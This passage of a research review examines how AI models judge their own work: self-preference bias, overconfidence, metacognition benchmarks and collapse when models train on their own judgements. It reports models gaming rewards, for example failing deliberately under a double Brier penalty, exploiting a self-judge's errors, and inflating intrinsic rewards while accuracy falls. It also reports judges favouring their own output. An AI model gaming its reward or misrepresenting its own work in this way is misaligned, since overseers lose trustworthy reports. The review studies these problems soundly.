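The main experiment used questions from MMLU, each with four options. The researchers presented every option in turn, so the models had to judge answers they would not have chosen as well as those they would. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when they asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage stated by the model, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". Confidence was higher on every measure when the answer appeared as the model's own:

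| Measure | Rise in confidence | Rise in calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Verbal rating | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

These averages combine very different results from different models. Confidence stated as a percentage rose by 1.5 points for the larger Llama and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen. The average effect also appeared in mathematics word problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, the effect ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points.

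The answer was worded the same in both places, so the familiarity of the text cannot easily explain the gap. The model's actual preference for an answer cannot easily explain it either, because at least three of the four options were not its first choice. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, should have had the opposite effect and raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own reply as one it must have had reason to give. However, one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and this difference in wording may account for some of the effect.

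Models were also overconfident in answers attributed to the user. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's reply, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message. A separate comparison suggests that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, is another source of overconfidence. It raised calibration error by about 13 points, while the chat format added fewer than 3.

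The proposed remedy is to put the model's answer in a user message before asking for its confidence. This requires no further training and removes the extra calibration error shown in the table. But three quarters of the answers in the main experiment were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. The researchers did not report how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a coding assistant that rated its new checklist as though a user had written it might just become less confident in all its changes.

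Attribution also affected models' responses in related experiments. Chen, Su and Chiang (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, gave AI agents the same false claim under different labels. The agents corrected it more often when it was labelled as coming from an outside source than when it was labelled as their own thought. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) examined how eight models associated positive words with the names of AI models and companies. The models favoured whichever identity the researchers had assigned them, even if it was false. Associating words is very different from judging code, but the result suggests that a label can produce self-preference even without familiar text to judge.

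### Has the bias faded in newer models?

Many published flaws of language models disappear within a year or two. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across release dates and compared the effect expected in September 2026 with the original one. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the effect remained:

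| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Expired | 22 |
| Weakened | 17 |
| Persisted | 8 |
| Strengthened | 3 |

The expired findings included miscounting letters, inventing citations and giving up correct answers when challenged, but judges' self-preference was one of the three findings that had strengthened. Better models therefore still have this bias, even though they no longer make many other errors. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, compared 20 models and also found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

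Queen and Zou reused the original set-ups, so if the original experiment did not separate self-preference from poor judging, theirs would not either. A trend across 20 models can also have exceptions. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

Models once preferred abstracts written by AI to those written by people, but the trend has since reversed. The reversal seems to count against the familiarity account. If judges simply favoured the kind of text that language models produce, their preference for AI-written abstracts and their self-preference should have moved together. However, abstracts from older models may be less predictable to newer ones, or just worse.

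The bias may also grow as a system revises its own work. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues studied six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics, and found that repeated rounds of self-feedback and revision amplified the models' bias towards their own output.

### How close is this to the human illusion?

Irrelevant information can raise a model's confidence, much as large type raised people's predictions of their own recall. This is the best-supported part of the comparison between models and people. For models, the irrelevant information is who appears to have given the answer, so the error is more like people's tendency to favour whatever is associated with themselves than like an illusion of fluency. There is also good evidence that some models, when acting as judges, favour their own failed work, although the size of the bias varies greatly between models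 and tasks.

The evidence linking predictability to undeserved high ratings is only suggestive. Rhodes and Castel could show the same word in different sizes and see whether people's predictions changed. A comparable test of a model judge would make an answer more or less predictable while keeping its content, quality, style and apparent author the same, which is hard because rewording an answer usually changes its style too. The human experiments also asked people to predict their own later performance, whereas model judges rate finished text. A bias in those ratings does not establish that a model would also overestimate how well it will do on the next task.

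## How well do AI systems know what they can and cannot do?

To choose which weaknesses to work on, a system has to predict which tasks it will fail. People usually cite the Dunning–Kruger effect here, the finding that humans with little skill at a task greatly overestimate how well they do it.

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" because they lack the knowledge needed both to avoid mistakes and to notice them. For example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as spotting an ungrammatical one. They tested this in four studies of humour, grammar and logical reasoning. In the first, 65 Cornell University students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely they agreed with seven professional comedians. The students then ranked their own ability to recognise what is funny against that of other Cornell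 students. On average, they put themselves in the 66th percentile. The 16 lowest scorers put themselves in the 58th percentile, but their scores averaged in the 12th. The highest scorers underestimated themselves. Across the four studies, the bottom quarter scored in the 12th percentile but put themselves in the 62nd.

### A disputed cause

The same results could appear even if skilled and unskilled people judged themselves equally badly. Suppose everyone starts by guessing the 66th percentile, then raises or lowers that guess by only a fifth of a point for each point their true rank is above or below the 50th. Someone in the 12th percentile would guess the 58th, as the weakest students did, and someone in the 88th would guess about the 74th. The weaker person's guess would be 46 points too high and the stronger person's 14 points too low, although both followed the same rule.

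McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, call this the noise-plus-bias account. People's guesses about themselves are imprecise and tend towards a common default, which is optimistic because most people think they are better than average. Luck in the test adds to the pattern, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so even an accurate view of their ability looks inflated next to their score.

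Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of the objection. They replied that regression alone would make the top quarter as wrong as the bottom quarter, and the two were not equally wrong. But an optimistic default explains that asymmetry, as the example shows. Their stronger evidence is that training in logical reasoning helped weak students recognise how limited their ability had been. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites the two later studies in the original paper, along with follow-up research, as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* goes further, saying that researchers have repeatedly refuted the claim that statistical artefacts explain the whole pattern.

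McIntosh and colleagues tested the dual burden more directly. They gave 151 people visual reasoning puzzles, using 48 to measure skill and a separate 90 to measure confidence, which limits the effect of luck. Weaker performers' confidence was less accurate at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they had less information to go on and used it as efficiently as anyone else. They were also less confident than the strong performers. Their poor scores, rather than a lack of insight, produced nearly all of the apparent overestimation. Low scorers still overestimate themselves, but this result makes it doubtful that a special blindness to incompetence is the reason.

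In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people who answered yes-or-no questions in an online experiment and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The people got 66% right and expected 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate but far more overconfident. Sun and colleagues interpret the difference as a Dunning–Kruger effect and report a stronger one in more advanced models such as GPT-4o and o1. The stronger effect in advanced models fits poorly with the original claim that the least able overestimate themselves most.

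### From finished answers to predictions

Early research on whether models know what they know was fairly encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its answer by the probability it gave the word "true". They also tested whether models could predict which questions they would get right. Steyvers and Peters list this work among studies that found models could recognise the limits of their knowledge, and that larger models did so better. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use both methods.

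Later comparisons with people gave mixed results. Steyvers and Peters cite an experiment in which people and models were both overconfident on the same tasks, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But Liu and colleagues note that the models in that line of work, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence based on how they had just performed.

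A model that is usually right can also appear to know itself better than it does. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's replies about whether it knew the answer matched its results on 90.7% of questions. But it answered 92.7% correctly, so it would have scored higher by claiming to know every answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also have scored higher that way.

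To remove this advantage, Park and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and $F$ is the same share for wrongly answered questions. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations. A model that makes the claim equally often in both cases scores 0, and a score of 2.5 is close to perfect. Gemini claimed to know 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, for a score of 0.68. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude 0.95, which Park and colleagues regard as moderate. Claude still claimed to know about half of the questions it got wrong.

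Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that they could not solve a task before estimating their chance of success.

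In the next experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for each task it solved and lost a dollar for each one it accepted but failed. Each model could solve about half of its tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how often it accepted and roughly broke even.

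Sonnet had not become better at telling good contracts from bad ones. It already had some ability to do so, but had made little use of it because it accepted almost every contract. The models' choices were also roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, so the losses came from inflated estimates rather than reckless decisions. In the monitoring and control framework, this is a failure of monitoring.

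### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty?

A model could predict many of its failures without knowing anything about itself, because long, obscure questions are hard for most models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models also know anything about their own particular abilities. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming.

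The analysis treated each "yes" or "no" as the result of a hidden rating that either passes a model's threshold or doesn't. If two models rate difficulty in the same way but one has a lower threshold, that model should be the one that says "yes" whenever they disagree. Factual questions roughly followed this pattern. On general knowledge, a single shared scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in the hidden ratings, and the models differed mainly in how hard they had to rate a question before saying "no". No single scale fitted the mathematics and programming questions, where the method's assumptions also did not hold.

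The shared scale was only a rough guide to what the models could do. Its correlation with a similar scale of actual performance was 0.59 across all the general-knowledge questions, but only 0.23 for questions on which the models disagreed. Much of the apparent self-knowledge therefore came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong.

Moran and Whiting also tested whether a difference in confidence between two models predicts a difference in results. Let $c_A$ be 1 if model A says it can answer a question and 0 if not, and let $r_A$ be 1 if it then gets the question right and 0 if not. With the same notation for model B, the test compares two differences across all the questions:

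$$\tau_{AB} = \tau_b\bigl(c_A - c_B,\; r_A - r_B\bigr)$$

The function $\tau_b$ is Kendall's rank correlation. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it cannot. The correlation rises if Claude answers correctly and Gemini does not, and falls if the reverse happens. A shared estimate of the question's difficulty cannot raise the correlation here, because it affects both models' predictions alike.

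The average correlation was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. These values are slightly above chance, but differences in overall ability can produce them without any knowledge of particular questions. For example, a model that always refuses to answer and always says it cannot would appear to predict its own failures very well compared with a model that tries. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics set.

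That exception came mostly from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often attempted it first and based their answer on the result. Between two reasoning models, the correlation was not statistically significant.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked one model per benchmark, or two for general knowledge, the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this with the average reply of all the models. The figures are AUROC values for predicting the one model's results, so 0.5 is chance:

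| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | Average of all models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

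The group predicted a model's results at least as well as the model itself did. In three of the six subjects, a very simple program also did this by counting features such as hedges and the word "stuck" in the model's reasoning about its confidence. The models' text therefore contained signs of trouble that their final "yes" or "no" answers did not reflect.

The pairwise test records only "yes" or "no", so it cannot distinguish a model that is 95% sure from one that is 60% sure. A graded scale might reveal individual self-knowledge that this test missed, although the repeated questions in the follow-up did provide a rough scale, and the group still did as well or better. Some questions may also have become ambiguous when the researchers removed the accompanying passages. Steyvers and Peters cite contrary evidence from Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better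 than other models could.

Moran and Whiting exclude what a model learns by attempting a problem. That makes sense if the aim is to detect introspection, but a self-improving system has no reason to exclude this information. A coding assistant can find out whether it is bad at tasks spanning several files by trying some, provided it can tell whether it succeeded. If it relied on its confidence instead, it might work on a skill that is hard for models in general and miss a weakness of its own.

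### Agents' forecasts on long tasks

Trying a task first helps only if the system can recognise failure when it happens. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted the repair. Other copies estimated its chance of success, either before the work began, part of the way through, or after reading the finished code. None of them could run the tests. Some of the copies that read the finished code had instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate:

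| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini succeeded least often of the three models and overestimated its success the most. This pattern, which resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, can arise in models, as in people, when all of them are equally optimistic. If all three models had predicted a 70% chance of success on every task, Gemini's overestimate would still have been the largest.

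All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work began than after reading the result. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant, but a plausible explanation is that seeing a finished answer makes success look more likely. In one case, a copy of the model that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. A copy that read the finished code judged its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the repair failed. Similarly, students who could see the answer to a word pair overestimated their chance of recalling it.

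Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell slightly further on repairs that succeeded than on those that failed. A system that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would have been at least as likely to abandon a repair that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

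Instructing the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates and their calibration error. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones, though the difference was again too small to be statistically reliable. GPT's estimates fell equally on both, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at finding failures. The bug search more than doubled the cost of each review, from 23 to 52 cents.

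Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the models were overconfident because they favored their own repairs. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own repairs than for those of another model family, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs above its own. The estimates were overconfident for every combination of estimating model and repairing model.

Barkan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 499 easier repairs and asked the model doing the work for an estimate after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues later saw in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also differed in who judged the work. A model may find it harder to give up on its own unfinished work than a separate copy does. Sonnet's forecasts improved early on and then became worse than at the start, because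 its confidence kept rising on the repairs it would fail. Only four of the ten models could separate successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step. Models with reasoning training did no better than the rest.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that early signs of uncertainty could not predict failure in research tasks that require long searches for information. Agents on such tasks often abandon one line of search for another, so doubts about the first may have little to do with the final answer. All these results come from particular models, and the ones in the table date from around the end of 2025. Newer models may forecast better, but more capable models did not reliably forecast better in the experiments by Barkan and colleagues.

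### Rewarding honest probabilities

Ordinary training gives models little reason to be modest. If a model earns a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it loses nothing by being sure of everything. Developers can change this by also rewarding the accuracy of the model's stated confidence. The usual choice is the Brier score, which penalises the square of the error. Let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is $1-(c-y)^2$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is:

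$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when $c = p$, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of success. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If the model has a 70% chance of success, its average reward is 0.79 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error would remove this property. The average reward would then be 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

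But the term $p(1-p)$ leaves a loophole. It is zero when success is certain and also when failure is certain. A model that cannot be sure of a right answer can easily be sure of a wrong one, state a confidence of 0%, and collect the full reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models learn to do this. They trained a small Qwen model with several rewards on questions about a set of source texts, some of which they had removed to make the questions harder:

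| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers plus double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Adding a point for each right answer removes the incentive to fail deliberately, provided the point is large enough relative to the Brier penalty. If the penalty has weight $k$, a model that has a probability $p$ of being right and reports it honestly earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average. When $k$ is 1, this equals $p^2$, so improving the chance of success always raises the expected reward. When $k$ is 2, the expected reward is negative for any chance between 0 and 50%, while a deliberate failure with 0% confidence earns exactly zero. The model should then give up on questions it would probably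 get wrong. The last row of the table fits this, with the greatest proportional loss on the hardest questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied only "Unknown". The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

This kind of failure would be dangerous in a self-improving system because anyone who looked only at calibration would count the change as a success, even though the system had become worse.

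Park and colleagues avoided the loophole with a simpler reward, which gave the model one point for a right answer and one for correctly saying whether it knew the answer. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to its internal settings, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes that scored best. The $d'$ score of a small Qwen model rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the scores of the three commercial models, and it also answered more questions correctly. The improvement carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English. It also held for invented facts that the researchers had taught the model before this training, so the model had not just learned which familiar topics it could handle.

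These gains all concern short factual questions. Liu and colleagues review studies in which models had particular trouble predicting the difficulty of tasks that were hard or unlike their training. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen agent on simulated household chores that take many steps. At each step the agent stated its chance of completing the whole chore, and a Brier-based reward scored that estimate against the outcome. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many chores as before. In the first three steps, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format.

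Some of such an agent's apparent foresight may only reflect how long it has been working. In two of three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success on recorded attempts better than the trained confidence did. Hathidara therefore separated two abilities that a single score combines: recognising which chores the agent tends to fail, and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. Training mainly improved the first. That ability could let an agent pick out its weak areas, but to decide whether a change had helped, it would have to compare attempts at the same task, which the trained agent still had difficulty with.

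## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgement?

A coding assistant that overrates its repairs will keep some bad ones, but the model behind it stays the same. If its developers then train the model on those ratings, the model learns the errors, and the retrained model rates the next round of repairs.

Developers do this in several ways. The simplest is to fine-tune a model on its own answers. The model answers a set of questions, sometimes discards low-confidence answers, and is then trained to produce the rest. A model can also score its own answers, for instance from 1 to 10, and be trained to favour those that score highly. Yuan and colleagues (2024) called such systems self-rewarding language models. The third approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. The reward usually comes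 from checking attempts against known answers or running tests. An intrinsic reward is instead based on the model's confidence or how well its answers agree with each other, so it doesn't require known correct answers.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides intrinsic rewards into two groups. Certainty rewards are higher when the model gives high probability to the tokens it writes. Ensemble rewards measure agreement between attempts, usually by majority vote. For example, the model might answer a question eight times, and each attempt that matches the most common answer earns a point. Intrinsic rewards are attractive because they don't require correct answers, which are expensive and become harder to get as models overtake the experts who would supply them.

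### When self-judgement helps

Training on self-judgement brings in no outside information. Any gain has to come from something the model can already recognise but does not reliably produce. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this as the generation-verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\bigl(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\bigr) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that generates answers and $J(f)$ is its average accuracy. The judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The gap is the weighted average accuracy of the answers minus $J(f)$. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

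Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges its own answers, keeping 32 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Of the 56 it keeps, 57% are right, 17 points above the original 40%. Training on those 56 could raise its accuracy by about the size of this gap. If it had kept 80% of both kinds, the gap would have been zero. The gap therefore depends on how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones to the same question, which was still difficult for Hathidara's trained agent. Song and colleagues found that every model gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score, but such generous marking does no harm if wrong answers get tens less often than right ones.

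Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models released up to 2024, sampling 128 answers to each question. With nearly every method of judging, the smallest models had no gap on mathematics problems, although they solved some of them. With some methods, larger models removed a larger share of their errors. But size did not help with factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised that by at most 0.3 percentage points. Recognising the right fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, much as Kruger and Dunning argued that recognising correct grammar takes the same knowledge as producing it.

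Only the largest models improved at sudoku by filtering their own answers, even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. The smaller models could not carry out the check. Filtering nearly tripled Qwen-2 72B's success rate on small puzzles, from 8.8% to about 26%.

The gap also closes quickly. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank at a similar rate in all four, falling almost to zero within two or three rounds. After training, the models were more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognise rare correct answers, so training made those answers even less likely. In the two smallest models, the first round raised accuracy by more than the gap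 could explain, because they also learned to write answers in the format that the scoring program required.

Combining ways of judging can widen the gap. Qwen-2 1.5B had a gap of 5.3 points when answers were selected by the probability it gave the word "Correct", and 2.8 points when they were selected by its scores from 1 to 10. When answers had to pass both tests, the gap was 7.7 points.

### How training sharpens the majority answer

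At the start of training, a majority vote over a model's answers is often more accurate than a single answer. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the most common of many answers is almost always right. Training the model towards the vote makes its single answers just as accurate. This process is called sharpening, and He and colleagues show why it also makes wrong answers more common when they are already in the majority.

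In each step, training seeks a new model $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the current model $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

The second term is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how much that costs. The best solution multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, $r$ is 1 for outputs that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer starts with probability $p$, its new probability is:

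$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula.

Take two questions and set $1/\beta$ to 0.5, so that each step multiplies the odds by about 1.65. On one question, the majority answer is correct and starts at 60%. On the other, it is wrong and starts at 45%. The reward stays fixed within each step, which runs all the way to its optimum, and a new vote then sets the reward for the next:

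| Step | Correct majority | Wrong majority | Mean confidence | Majority answers correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 60.0% | 45.0% | 52.5% | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | 71.2% | 57.4% | 64.3% | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | 80.3% | 69.0% | 74.6% | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 87.1% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 91.7% | 85.8% | 88.8% | 1 of 2 |
| 5 | 94.8% | 90.9% | 92.8% | 1 of 2 |

Mean confidence rises from about 53% to 93% during training, but half the majority answers stay wrong, so overconfidence grows from under 3 percentage points to 43. Mean confidence is also the average reward, so a process that used the reward to measure its progress would record a gain of 40 points.

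Part of that gain can be real. Suppose the correct answer to the second question starts at 30% and shrinks in proportion with the other minority answers, ending at 5%. The chance that a single answer is right, averaged over both questions, then rises from 45% to 50%. The model cannot improve further this way, because the vote is right on only one of the two questions.

He and colleagues prove that the probability of a model's most common answer converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. They tested this by training a model separately on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 attempts at each problem per step. The most common answers started with only 7% to 15% of the attempts. They remained the most common throughout training and had at least 98.5% of the attempts after 50 steps.

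The penalty slows this drift but does not limit the total, because each step measures the penalty from the latest version of the model. If training always measured it from the original model, a fixed reward could not push the two answers beyond the 71% and 57% reached in the first step.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with a majority-vote reward and once with the correct answers. At first, majority voting worked at least as well as the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on those problems fell.

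He et al. tried to prevent the fall by tuning the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts per problem, across five intrinsic rewards. Performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. They conclude that collapse is inevitable, but one of their comparisons supports this less clearly. A similar-sized Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout the run.

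The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Concentrating probability on few options at each token | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
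| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The answers are short because the reward depends on the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks with each added token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer, so the reward favours short answers whatever their content. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can then raise its average by padding an answer with phrases to which it assigns high probability.

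To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its original answer and became more confident in it.

A different form of self-judgement worked better. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and checking a proposed sum is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues rewarded models according to their own verdicts on whether their sums were correct. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, as the models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The success rate of a model already tuned to follow instructions rose from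 just over 60% to over 80%. He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, although the model is still the judge. Unlike a vote, it relies on the gap between generating and verifying that Song and colleagues measured.

He and colleagues found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. They propose using the training step at which a model collapses to test whether it is worth training, which they say takes little compute and needs no correct answers. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, and finding that point requires the correct answers.

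### Why the number of questions matters

Collapse depended on how many problems the model trained on. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. In three repetitions, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. The larger set also moved the model about twice as far from its original probabilities. Because training on small sets was stable, intrinsic rewards are safer for test-time training, in which a model adapts to the small set of problems it has to solve. Training on 40 competition problems improved results on those problems and on a separate competition.

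A stable run can still leave a model confidently wrong. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none was right, yet the reward was approaching its maximum. Accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the model had nearly mastered the 32 problems, and would not have known about the gains elsewhere. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case with no such gains. As Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on problems from the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, its agreement with itself approached 100% and its validation accuracy fell to zero.

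The formula for sharpening treats each question separately, so it cannot explain why adding questions causes collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the cause lies in the parameters that all questions share. In Ding's simplified model, $N$ questions each have two possible answers, and $z_i$ is the log-odds of one answer to question $i$. During training it changes at the rate:

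$$\dot{z}_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F(z_i)$ is the push from the question's own votes, $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push across all questions, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameters affect every answer. The first term makes the model more likely to give each question's majority answer, and it weakens as $N$ grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all the answers in the same direction and does not weaken as $N$ grows.

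If half the questions lean each way, the average push is zero. But random sampling soon creates a small imbalance, which grows as long as enough questions remain undecided. With three votes per question, a question is undecided while the probability of either answer is between 21% and 79%. A larger set of questions takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Past a critical number of questions, the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them.

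Ding tested this in a small neural network that compared sums of digits. A version designed without a shared direction never collapsed, but it began to collapse when Ding added one back. The theory was less successful at forecasting. Simulations based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases about whether collapse was the more likely outcome, no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

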